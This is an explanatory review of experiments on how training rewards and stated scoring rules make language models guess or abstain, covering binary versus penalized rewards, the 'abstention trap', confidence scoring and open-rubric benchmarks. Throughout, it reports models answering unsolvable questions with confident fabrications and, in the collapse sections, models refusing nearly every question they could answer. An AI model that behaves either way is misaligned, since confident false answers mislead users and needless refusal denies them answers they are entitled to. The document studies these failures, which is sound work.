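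Training the model to imitate example answers, and then on pairs of better and worse answers, mostly raised the share of these questions on which it abstained. The last stage, reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and other tasks that a program can check, lowered that share. But on questions with missing details, such as the one about the dog, abstention had already dropped sharply during imitation, before any reward was used, perhaps because the example answers covered few such questions.

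The best-known figure from *AbstentionBench* is a 24% average drop in abstention in two reasoning models, compared with the ordinary models they were built from. This is weaker evidence about rewards than it looks, because neither model learned its habits directly from a reward. Developers trained both, s1.1 and DeepSeek R1 Distill, to imitate the written reasoning of stronger models. The two models' reasoning often contained doubts that their final answers left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models can detect that a problem is unsolvable and answer it anyway.

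In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) used reinforcement learning to train four small open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, but all the problems had answers, so this reply never earned a point. On unanswerable word problems, the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 30% to 8%. The other three models ended at 0% or 1%.

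Refusals also became less common on factual questions such as "where are all aliens located?", although the training had covered only mathematics. This is some evidence that a habit of guessing can spread beyond the kinds of questions where it was rewarded.

Shi and colleagues then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions, on which only "I don't know" earned the point. One version left out a key detail of a puzzle about consecutive numbers on a blackboard. A model trained the ordinary way assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37, while a model trained on the mixture found that many lists would fit and answered "I don't know". Three of the four models refused 79% to 85% of the unanswerable word problems. The smallest model refused only 4% and didn't learn to refuse until 30% of the training problems were unanswerable. Accuracy on ordinary mathematics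 mostly fell by five points or less.

This comparison is controlled but narrow. A wrong answer to a solvable problem still carried no penalty, so the models learned to spot defective questions but gained no new incentive to answer "I don't know" to hard ones. One model later refused 99% of the unanswerable factual questions, but Shi and colleagues didn't test answerable ones, so it may simply have stopped answering factual questions.

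Human judgment can also favor guessing when there is no answer key. Leng and colleagues (2024) found in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that reward models trained on human preferences tend to give higher scores to answers that express high confidence, regardless of their quality. This may help explain why invented answers sound confident.

### How a group of answers becomes a training signal

Most of the controlled experiments use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It samples a group of answers to the same question, scores each one and works out its advantage:

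advantage = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The algorithm then makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The change depends on how an answer compares with the rest of its group.

The table gives the advantages for three groups of eight answers. The three-valued reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

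| Group | Reward | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 wrong, 2 abstentions | Binary | – | 0 | 0 |
| 6 wrong, 2 abstentions | Three-valued | – | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1 correct, 5 wrong, 2 abstentions | Binary | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| 1 correct, 5 wrong, 2 abstentions | Three-valued | +2.12 | +0.71 | −0.71 |
| 5 correct, 1 wrong, 2 abstentions | Binary | +0.77 | −1.29 | −1.29 |
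| 5 correct, 1 wrong, 2 abstentions | Three-valued | +0.71 | −0.71 | −2.12 |

Under the binary reward, an abstention and a wrong answer always have the same advantage, which is zero or negative. Under the three-valued reward, an abstention always has a higher advantage than a wrong answer, and its advantage is positive whenever the group has more wrong answers than correct ones. This condition corresponds to the 50% confidence threshold for an error penalty of 1. The algorithm applies the threshold by counting correct and wrong answers in the group, so the model never has to state how confident it is.

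### TruthRL

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, trained copies of the same models with each reward. They used the assistant versions of two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They trained the models on questions from CRAG, a factual benchmark, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets. In half the experiments, the models also received retrieved documents that might contain the answer. Each cell below gives the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, averaged over the four tests.

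| Model | Documents | Before this training | Binary reward | Three-valued reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | No | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0.0 | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 |
| Llama | Yes | 37.7 / 54.1 / 8.2 | 52.2 / 47.7 / 0.1 | 44.4 / 18.8 / 36.8 |
| Qwen | No | 22.7 / 61.4 / 15.9 | 28.6 / 70.6 / 0.8 | 18.6 / 12.9 / 68.5 |
| Qwen | Yes | 38.6 / 46.5 / 14.9 | 47.9 / 50.1 / 2.0 | 37.6 / 14.6 / 47.8 |

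The starting models abstained on 8% to 16% of the questions, and training with the binary reward almost eliminated abstentions. Since the copies differed only in the reward, the binary reward taught these models to guess. But Llama with documents gave fewer wrong answers after binary training than before, because its accuracy rose by more than its abstention rate fell.

The models trained with a reward for abstaining seem to have abstained selectively, rather than just saying "I don't know" more often regardless of the question. When given documents, the Llama copy trained with three reward values gave 28.9 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than the binary copy and only 7.8 fewer correct ones. If it had withheld the binary copy's answers at random, it would have lost slightly more correct answers than wrong ones. On a set of hard CRAG questions that almost no version could answer, it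 abstained 84.5% of the time, while the binary copy was wrong nearly every time.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining and kept the other two rewards fixed. With 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and a for an abstention, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above (1 + a)/2. Raising a from −0.5 to 0 and then to 0.5 moves this threshold from 25% to 50% and then to 75%. The abstention rate on CRAG rose from 15.4% to 24.0% and then to 33.7%, and the rate of wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% and then to 15.8%. Such an orderly response is hard to explain except by the reward.

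### Where other experiments agree and where they don't

*KARL*, from a team at Tsinghua University, repeats the comparison with the same two models. The team trained them on 19,200 questions from Natural Questions, a set based on real searches, and let them answer from memory. These are the results on that set, again as correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions:

| Reward | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
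|---|---|---|
| No further training | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0 | 23.0 / 44.5 / 32.5 |
| Binary | 56.3 / 43.7 / 0.0 | 37.0 / 63.0 / 0.0 |
| Three-valued | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6 | 11.9 / 5.1 / 83.0 |

The binary reward again eliminated abstention, even in Qwen, which had started by abstaining on a third of the questions. The results differ on how much the three-valued reward reduces accuracy. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, Llama's accuracy on the same set without documents stayed at 44%. In the Tsinghua runs, Llama's accuracy fell by 4 points and Qwen's fell by half. The training questions differed, so there is no reason to expect the same number of correct answers to be lost for each falsehood avoided.

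Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied the reward for abstaining on questions from medical entrance exams. They added "I don't know" to each question's four options. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite 2B: correct / abstained | Qwen3 4B: correct / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 0% | 61% / 0% |
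| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 7% | 60% / 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 78% | 56% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 100% | 48% / 41% |

On questions with four options, a threshold of 25% gives a model no more reason to abstain than formula scoring gives a student, and neither model abstained. As the reward changed from there, Qwen's behavior changed gradually, but Granite went from almost never abstaining to always abstaining. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but Granite's shift is far too large to be noise.

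On open-ended mathematics, the same kind of reward did not raise Granite's abstention rate, which was 0.03% before training and zero afterward. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the model samples, and Granite sampled almost no abstentions. Jha and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned the model on data in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, it abstained on 39% of the problems and got 26% wrong, about half the original share. However, it got only 35% right, compared with 66% for the copy trained without this fine-tuning.

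A reward needs only two values to encourage abstention, as long as an abstention scores higher than an error. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* gave Qwen3-8B a reward of 0 if its reply contradicted documents from the web and 1 if it didn't. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earned a 1. On short questions, wrong answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6%, and the model remained about as accurate when told to make its best guess.

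However, this reward alone sets a confidence threshold of 100%. Abstaining always earns 1, so a model that maximized only this reward would abstain whenever its answer might be wrong. To preserve the correct answers, the team relied on a second term in the training objective that penalized moving away from the starting model. They also stopped training early if any test of general ability fell by more than 10%.

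### How a penalty can silence a model

Granite's 100% abstention rate is an example of a common failure. A model that gets almost half of the exam questions right is probably more than 65% confident in some of its answers, so a 65% threshold shouldn't make it abstain on every question.

*KARL* calls this the "abstention trap" and traces it to the makeup of the groups. Early in training, many groups contain wrong answers and abstentions but no correct answers. Abstention has a positive advantage in all of these groups, as in the first group of the earlier table, and these groups outnumber the others from which the model could learn whether to abstain. The model therefore abstains more often before it has had time to improve its answers. Once every answer in a group is "I don't know", the rewards are all equal, so the advantages are zero and learning stops. In the Tsinghua runs with the smallest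 batches (64 questions), the three-valued reward drove the abstention rate to 100%.

Even a tiny reward for abstaining can make a model refuse almost every question. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia over several steps. Correct answers earned 1 and wrong ones 0. When refusing also earned 0, the model learned to answer 49% of the questions correctly. When refusing earned 0.05, it refused 99.9% of them and got none right. A refusal reward of 0.05 should discourage only answers with less than a 5% chance of being right, but a model that has not yet learned to search may have few better answers. If so, it refuses and never gets the practice that would raise its chances. When Zhang and colleagues first trained the model to imitate 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model, it refused only 44% of the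 questions, even with a refusal reward of 0.8.

Inaccurate grading can also make a model abstain on almost every question. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that graded the training answers with a simple rule, their Llama model abstained on about 96% of the CRAG questions and got none right. They think the rule failed to recognize answers that were partly right or worded differently. If a grader marks enough good answers as errors, a model earns more reward by abstaining than by answering.

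Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, offer a mathematical explanation for why models get stuck. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the starting model, called a KL anchor, and expect it to prevent extreme changes. Let a be the probability that the model answers a question, v the log-odds of answering, v₀ the starting value of v, and p the chance that the answer is right. With an error penalty of L and an anchor of strength β, training changes v in proportion to

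a(1 − a) × [(1 + L)p − L − β(v − v₀)]

The terms with L come from the reward, and the last term comes from the anchor. Both are multiplied by a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time and about 0.0001 when it answers once in 10,000 times. As the model stops answering, the anchor's pull back toward answering therefore weakens along with the reward's push toward abstaining.

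This does harm mostly because a model uses the same parameters for all questions. If each question had its own v, v would still rise on questions where p is above the threshold. Suppose that the model has a 90% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 20% chance on the other half, and that the penalty is 4.5, which puts the threshold at 82%. Answering earns 0.45 points on average on the first half and loses 3.4 on the second. The losses outweigh the gains in the updates to the shared parameters, so the model also stops answering the questions it knows. With a penalty of 1, answering everything would earn 0.1 points on average and the collapse wouldn't start. The collapse is easy to mistake for progress because the average reward climbs from below zero toward zero.

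Che and colleagues confirmed this in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They picked 500 questions that the model could answer and trained it on a mixture of easy and hard questions. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the probability of answering stayed at 1.000. So the penalties on hard questions had made the model stop answering easy ones. A 7-billion-parameter model stopped answering just as fast, rarely answered for about 6,000 steps and then recovered.

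The researchers chose training questions that met the conditions for collapse, and they made the model decide whether to answer with its first token. Models that refuse in their own words might behave differently. Meeting the conditions also doesn't guarantee collapse. Without documents, Wei and colleagues' Qwen model got only 35% of CRAG right when it always answered, so answering everything lost points. Yet after training with the three-valued reward, it still answered about a third of the questions.

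In the collapse, one reward caused the models to stop answering questions they had the knowledge to answer, which is the reverse of hallucination.

### Adjusting the reward to the question

The simplest fixes make the reward for abstaining depend on what the model can do. *KARL* proposes a reward that treats a question as within the model's reach if at least one answer in a group of sampled answers is correct. Abstaining then scores −1, the same as an error. If no answer is correct, abstaining scores +1. *KARL* also splits training into two stages. In the first, half of the questions keep an ordinary binary reward so that the model continues to practice answering. In the second, all questions use the new reward.

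On Natural Questions, the repaired Llama model got 42.7% right and 16.7% wrong. Both figures are higher than with the three-valued reward, so whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful errors are. Subtracting wrong answers from correct ones gives the repaired Llama model 26.0, compared with 23.4 under the three-valued reward, but gives the repaired Qwen model only 2.1, compared with 6.8. One reason for the extra errors may be that a single lucky guess makes a question count as within reach. A model with a 10% chance per guess will get at least one of eight guesses right 57% of the time, and the reward then penalizes it for abstaining.

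The Tsinghua team also tried a first stage with only binary rewards. The model stopped abstaining and did not start again in the second stage, however large the reward would have been, because it no longer produced any abstentions to reinforce. A developer who adds a reward for honesty at the end of a long run of binary training could run into the same problem.

Zhang and colleagues estimate in advance how often their search model succeeds on each question. They give a larger reward for refusing when success is unlikely, and reduce that reward when the model refuses more than expected. After the imitation stage, this raised the share of attempted answers that were right from 56% to 66% and lowered overall accuracy from 55% to 53%. A fixed refusal reward of 0.2 did worse on both measures.

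### Scoring stated confidence

Another approach removes the option to abstain during training and requires the model to state its confidence with every answer. The reward depends on both the answer and the confidence. Damani and colleagues proposed this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), using a rule that Glenn Brier devised in 1950 for scoring weather forecasts.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated confidence c and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average score is

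p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

Lower scores are better. The model's report doesn't affect the second term, and the first is smallest when c equals p, so the model gets its best average score by reporting its actual chance of being right. If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, stating 30% gives an average score of 0.21, while stating 90% gives 0.57. The squaring is essential because if the score were the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, the best report for the same answer would be 0%.

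With the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving absurd answers with 0% confidence, because the term p(1 − p) is 0 for an answer that is certain to be wrong. Damani and colleagues therefore add a point for being correct. An honest model's average reward is then p − p(1 − p), or p², which rises with its chance of being right. It rises very slowly when that chance is small, so Che and colleagues recommend giving correctness more weight than the Brier score.

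He, He and colleagues (2026) prove a connection between this combined reward and error penalties in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*. Suppose a user picks a threshold t at random between 0 and 1 and looks at the answer only if the stated confidence is above t. A correct answer then scores 1 − t, a wrong one −t and a hidden one 0. The combined reward is exactly twice the average of this score over all thresholds, so it trains a model for all error penalties at once, whereas a three-valued reward trains it for only one.

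Che and colleagues also expect it to avoid the collapse, because a model that has to answer every question can't stop answering. In their tests on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 43% to 69% and the Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. They used a small trained component to read the model's confidence from inside the network, so they didn't test whether the model could state it in words.

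A model trained this way still produces false answers, but it labels them with its confidence, and someone has to decide what to do with the labels. If an application shows an invented birthday without its "10% confident" label, users see a guess stated as fact.

### Training on a stated confidence target

In He and colleagues' proposed method, the user states the threshold in the prompt and the model decides whether to answer. An earlier attempt by Wu and colleagues failed. They gave the model a random target threshold t for each training question, with the matching error penalty, but the model behaved the same whatever the target was. They attributed this to the difficulty of training with many thresholds at once.

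He and colleagues found a more mundane cause in the formula for the advantage. Take a group with seven abstentions and one wrong answer. If the penalty is 1, the wrong answer's advantage is −2.65. If the penalty is 9, the wrong answer's reward is nine times as far from the average, but the standard deviation is also nine times as large, so the advantage is still −2.65. The same cancellation happens in any group with only two different rewards, and most groups had only one or two. The model couldn't learn to respond to the target because the target had almost no effect on the advantages. Che and colleagues derived the same effect independently and point out that, when answers are rare, every penalty acts like a penalty of 1, so a developer who sets the threshold at 90% may unknowingly train for 50%.

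The solution is to drop the division by the standard deviation. Without it, very large penalties make training unstable, so He and colleagues gradually scale down the rewards for high targets, which doesn't change when answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining. With Qwen3-4B, raising the target from 10% to 90% increased the abstention rate from about 19% to 49% and accuracy on attempted questions from about 68% to 81%. Changing the target had little effect on copies trained with the binary reward, the fixed three-valued reward or Wu and colleagues' method.

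The average accuracy of 81% is still below the 90% target, and the shortfall was much larger on factual recall. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, accuracy on attempted questions fell short of the target by an average of 38 percentage points, compared with 39 points with the binary reward. The trained model attempted fewer questions, but most of its answers were still wrong. A 30-billion-parameter model did little better.

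He and colleagues attribute this to missing knowledge, but a model that lacks a fact can still abstain. Either these models can only weakly distinguish facts they have learned from facts they haven't, or training on mathematics and one set of factual questions didn't teach them to use that distinction. The method works best on mathematics, where He and colleagues could change the target by one percentage point at a time and see a fairly smooth response. It is much less effective at preventing invented birthdays.

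### Small models and commercial ones

Nearly all the models in these experiments have between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, and most of the training used short questions with a single correct answer. Wei and colleagues also trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and its rate of wrong answers fell from 28.6% to 21.0% with no loss of accuracy. The effect was much weaker than in the smaller models, partly because the larger model made fewer errors before training.

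We don't know whether the same thing happens in models such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, because their developers don't publish the rewards they use. A commercial model's training combines many rewards for different kinds of work, and some of them may already penalize false answers. The experiments show that a binary reward can produce guessing in a model that used to abstain, but they don't measure how much of a commercial model's guessing comes from such a reward, from raters' preference for confidence, or from pretraining.

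These experiments also don't test whether leaderboards influence which models developers choose to build, but they do measure how much accuracy a model loses when it is trained to be more cautious. In the four TruthRL comparisons, the copy trained with the three-valued reward scored 6 to 10 points lower on accuracy than the copy trained with the binary one. A laboratory that switched from the binary reward to the three-valued one would see its model's score fall by about that much on any benchmark that counts only correct answers.

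## Prompt experiments that state the cost of a wrong answer

Kalai and colleagues suggest writing the scoring rule into each question so that cautious models don't lose points on accuracy benchmarks. A cautious model could then guess when a test has no penalty for errors, keeping its place on the leaderboard, and still say "I don't know" in ordinary use. This works only if models change their behavior when a prompt states the penalty for a wrong answer. In most of the experiments so far they do, but by much less than the stated penalty calls for.

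### Open rubrics

Kalai and colleagues call a question "open rubric" if the test taker can see how errors and abstentions are scored, and "closed rubric" if not. Their 2025 preprint has a template for an instruction that states the scoring. With a threshold of 75%, the model is to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a mistake loses 3 points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. When errors carry no penalty, the instruction becomes "Make your best guess even if you are unsure".

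India's JEE and NEET entrance exams and the Mathematical Association of America's contests have penalized wrong answers or given credit for blanks, and candidates can read the scoring rule in the instructions. Researchers who penalized language models for errors had mostly applied the penalty only when adding up the score, so the models could not adjust their answers to it.

An open rubric also avoids disputes over the right penalty. A developer whose model is suited to a 90% threshold can fairly object to a benchmark with a hidden threshold of 50%. When each question states its threshold, a single model can be the best at all of them, and the benchmark's makers could even pick the thresholds at random. Kalai and colleagues call the ideal "behavioral calibration", meaning that the model answers when its chance of being right is above the stated threshold and abstains when it is below. An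 auditor can check this by comparing right and wrong answers across thresholds, without asking the model for a confidence figure.

Kalai and colleagues want these instructions in the main benchmarks because a good hallucination test is not enough by itself, as the history of SimpleQA suggests. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, sorts answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted. It describes the ideal model as one that answers as many questions correctly as possible and skips those it is not confident about. But Kalai and colleagues point out that people often report only the accuracy.

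### The experiment in *Nature*

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to see which kind of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a method that reduces hallucination.

The method was a consistency check. The model answered the same question twice, independently, and then checked whether the answers agreed. If they did, the user got the first answer, and otherwise "I don't know". This works because a model that makes up a birthday will often give a different one the next time.

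These results show the effect of the check when the models saw only the question, with no scoring rule. The paper gives the share of right answers and the score with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. Subtracting the score from the share of right answers gives the share of wrong answers, which may be off by a point because of rounding.

| Model | Right / wrong, no check | Right / wrong, with check |
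|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 28% | 61% / 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 44% | 42% / 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 47% | 36% / 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 30% | 34% / 20% |

The check removed between 10 and 32 wrong answers per 100 questions, along with between 3 and 13 right ones. Most users would probably accept that trade-off, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models.

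Kalai and colleagues then added the scoring rule to each question, with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. They worded it as partial credit for abstaining, and a small trial with the penalty wording gave similar results. These are the average scores per question for penalties of 0 and 1:

| Model | Check | Penalty 1, hidden | Penalty 0, stated | Penalty 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | No | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
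| Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | No | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | No | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

When the prompt stated the rule, the check raised every model's score at every penalty, including 0, so a developer would have a reason to adopt the check whatever the penalty.

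The result for a penalty of 0 is less impressive than it looks, because Kalai and colleagues used a different check there from the one that had lowered accuracy. Since the instructions ruled out abstaining, this check picked the better of the two answers and never replaced them with "I don't know". The gain of one or two points comes from having a second try at the question, not from abstention. This is still a fair use of an open rubric, because a program that has the scoring rule can switch methods to suit it.

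Even when the penalty of 1 was hidden, the check raised all four scores, and Grok 4's went from 0.02 to 0.21. A developer who cares about a penalized score would therefore adopt the check even without an open rubric. The open rubric matters most on tests without a penalty, where it lets the developer of a cautious model avoid losing points.

The table also shows that stating the penalty of 1, without adding the check, raised the score by 3 points in 100 for Gemini 3 Pro, 7 for Claude Opus 4.5, 13 for GPT-5 and 20 for Grok 4. The Algorithmic Bridge's claim that system prompts and prompt engineering are of little use against guessing seems too pessimistic given these gains.

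### A cautious model told to guess

The instruction to guess had its largest effect in a smaller comparison in the same paper, between GPT-5-mini and the older o4-mini. Kalai and colleagues had already used these models in their September 2025 post for OpenAI, which calls the newer one gpt-5-thinking-mini. There they showed that a model that hallucinates more can score higher on accuracy. For *Nature*, they ran both models on SimpleQA again.

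| Source and prompt | Model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's post | GPT-5-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| OpenAI's post | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| *Nature*, question only | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| *Nature*, question only | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| *Nature*, told to guess | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| *Nature*, told to guess | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

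GPT-5-mini's accuracy was 6 percentage points lower in *Nature* than in the post, and its abstention rate was 11 points higher. The post's figures came from OpenAI's system card, while the *Nature* runs went through an outside service with default settings, which may explain the differences. In both sources, o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives far more false answers, so the argument holds with either set of figures.

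When the prompt told GPT-5-mini to guess, it left only 1.5% of the questions unanswered and got 21.8% right, overtaking o4-mini at 20.2%. The older model hardly changed because it was already guessing. GPT-5-mini had looked less knowledgeable on the ordinary test mainly because it was less willing to guess.

The same figures suggest that GPT-5-mini had been abstaining mostly on questions it would have got wrong. After the instruction, it answered about 62 more questions in every 100, but its correct answers rose by only about 6. If it mostly kept its earlier answers, about 9% of the new ones were right, compared with 43% of those it gave before the instruction.

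### Penalties of 3 and 9

Telling a model to guess requires less of it than stating a high penalty for wrong answers, because with a penalty the model has to work out which of its answers are likely enough to be correct.

In the four larger models, abstention increased with the stated threshold "in all cases but one", according to Kalai and colleagues. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the check scored below zero, worse than a program that replied "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions.

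A score is negative at a penalty of 3 if fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were right, and at a penalty of 9 if fewer than 90% were. A model that got 60 questions right and 10 wrong and abstained on 30 would score −30 at a penalty of 9, although 86% of its answers were right. The negative score at a penalty of 3 is harder to excuse, because a model that abstained properly could have avoided it by getting three out of four attempted answers right.

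The consistency check shows that the models could have done better. Gemini 3 Pro's answers with no rule in the prompt would score about −0.13 at a penalty of 3 without the check and about +0.34 with it. Telling the model about the penalty, without the check, still left its score below zero. Comparing two of Gemini 3 Pro's own answers was therefore a better guide to when it should abstain than its response to the rule. The same was true of GPT-5 at a penalty of 1, where the check alone gave 0.28 and the stated rule alone gave 0.18. The two methods worked about equally well for Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

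Kalai and colleagues interpret the negative scores as strong overconfidence, which is one possible explanation. A model that overestimates its chance of being right can lose points even if it follows the rule perfectly. But a model with a good estimate would also lose points if it answered regardless. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from scores alone, so they have tried splitting the task into parts.

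### Doing the sums without the question

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) put penalties for wrong answers into prompts in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, which appeared six months before OpenAI's paper. (A different Wu and colleagues tried to train a model on random targets.) They tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, a general academic test and GPQA. Each question had four options, and refusing to answer scored 0.

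The table gives the six models' average score on GPQA as a share of the maximum. A penalty of 1 equals the credit for one correct answer. The last row used three separate prompts, one for answering the question, one for estimating confidence and one for deciding whether to refuse.

| Prompt | Penalty 8 | Penalty 4 | Penalty 1/4 | Penalty 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring not mentioned | −3.66 | −1.59 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
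| Scoring stated | −3.47 | −1.52 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Scoring stated, three prompts | −1.31 | −0.94 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

Stating the penalty for a wrong answer barely helped when the penalty was large and did slight harm when it was small. With penalties of 1/4 and 1/8, even a blind guess among four options gains points on average, so a model should never refuse to answer. The models sometimes refused anyway.

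The researchers also tried a rule under which a correct answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point. Seeing that refusing is best under this rule takes no knowledge of science. The models still refused only 6% to 42% of the GPQA questions.

To test whether the models could do the arithmetic, Wu and colleagues replaced the exam question with a bet, a choice among four boxes with the same scoring. Under the rule where answering could only lose points, the models now declined 93% to 99% of the time. So they could work out when a bet was bad, but mostly failed to apply this when they also had a question to answer.

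Splitting the task into three separate prompts helped. On GPQA, with a penalty of 8 points for a wrong answer, GPT-4o scored −3.34 when the prompt didn't mention scoring, −3.21 when it did, and −0.05 when the task was split. Listing the same three steps inside one prompt gave no consistent benefit. The models calculated the expected score much more often when the decision had its own prompt. In one sample output, the model reasoned that a 95% chance of gaining 1 point and a 5% chance of losing 8 came to +0.55, so it should answer. In another, with the same confidence and penalty, the model skipped the calculation and concluded that the possible loss was too large.

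When Wu and colleagues asked the model how confident it was in its answer, they showed it either the answer alone or the answer with the reasoning behind it. Including the reasoning made calibration worse, and leaving it out gave a higher final score in 10 of 12 comparisons.

Two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, showed the same pattern on GPQA. At a penalty of 8, stating the scoring raised DeepSeek-R1's score from −1.68 to −1.41, and splitting the task raised it to −0.23. All of these models are old now, and stated penalties had more effect on the newer models in the *Nature* experiment. But even the best results in the GPQA table are below zero at the high penalties, so the models would still have scored higher by refusing every question.

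### Whether decisions follow stated confidence

The results were worse in a more recent test. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told ten models the penalty for a wrong answer, which went as high as 100 points, and asked them either to answer and state their confidence or to reply "ABSTAIN". The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and a set of school mathematics problems. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models almost never abstained, whatever the penalty, and their stated confidence hardly changed either.

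The researchers then decided for the models whether to answer. They kept each answer and its stated confidence, but withheld any answer whose confidence fell below the threshold for that penalty. Here are some results for Humanity's Last Exam at penalties of 10 and above. The scores are divided by 1 plus the penalty, so a model that is always wrong gets close to −1 and one that always abstains gets 0.

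| Model | Average stated confidence | Score, model decides | Score, threshold decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | −0.85 | −0.17 |

All ten models improved. Wang and colleagues conclude that models often "know" they might be wrong but fail to act on it.

This goes too far for Humanity's Last Exam, where the models' stated confidence was poorly calibrated. GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence averaged 91%, with a calibration error of 84 points, so nearly all its answers were wrong. When a model is wrong this often, almost any rule that makes it abstain more will raise its score, even if its stated confidence carries little information. None of the ten models scored above zero when the confidence threshold determined whether they answered.

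The GPQA results are better evidence because the models' stated confidence was much closer to their actual accuracy. GPT-5-nano's calibration error was about 9 points, and applying the threshold raised its average score over all penalties from 0.16 to 0.26. Gemini 3 Flash improved only from 0.37 to 0.39. These results support the claim that models fail to use helpful confidence information when deciding whether to answer, but the resulting loss in score is fairly small for the best models.

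The prompt may also have pushed the models toward answering. The option to abstain was followed immediately by the instruction "Provide your best answer in your own words". A second version added an instruction to abstain if confidence was too low, but it kept the request for a best answer and made almost no difference. GPT-5-mini, one of the ten models, can abstain, since in the *Nature* runs it left 63% of SimpleQA unanswered when the prompt didn't mention a penalty. The questions differed too, and a model may recognize that it doesn't know a date more easily than that its solution to a hard problem is wrong.

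*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a much closer link between confidence and decisions. The researchers measured the confidence of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and then gave it the option to abstain. When the instructions stated no confidence threshold, the model tended to answer if its confidence was above about 39% and to abstain otherwise. When the instructions stated a threshold, the model abstained more as the threshold rose, and its decisions also depended on its confidence.

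The model still gave its confidence too little weight. A rise of 10 points in confidence offset a rise of only about 6.6 points in the threshold, which made the model somewhat too cautious. The frontier models in *Nature* were not cautious enough. Models seem able to respond to a stated threshold in a graded way, but how well they do so varies a lot with the model, the questions and the wording.

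### Objections to the reform

Users almost never tell a chatbot how confident it should be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and say that closed rubrics are closer to real use in this respect. A company that builds a medical or legal service on a language model could set a confidence threshold in the hidden instructions sent with every request. A fixed threshold would not help someone who asks a general chatbot about a drug dose one minute and a film the next.

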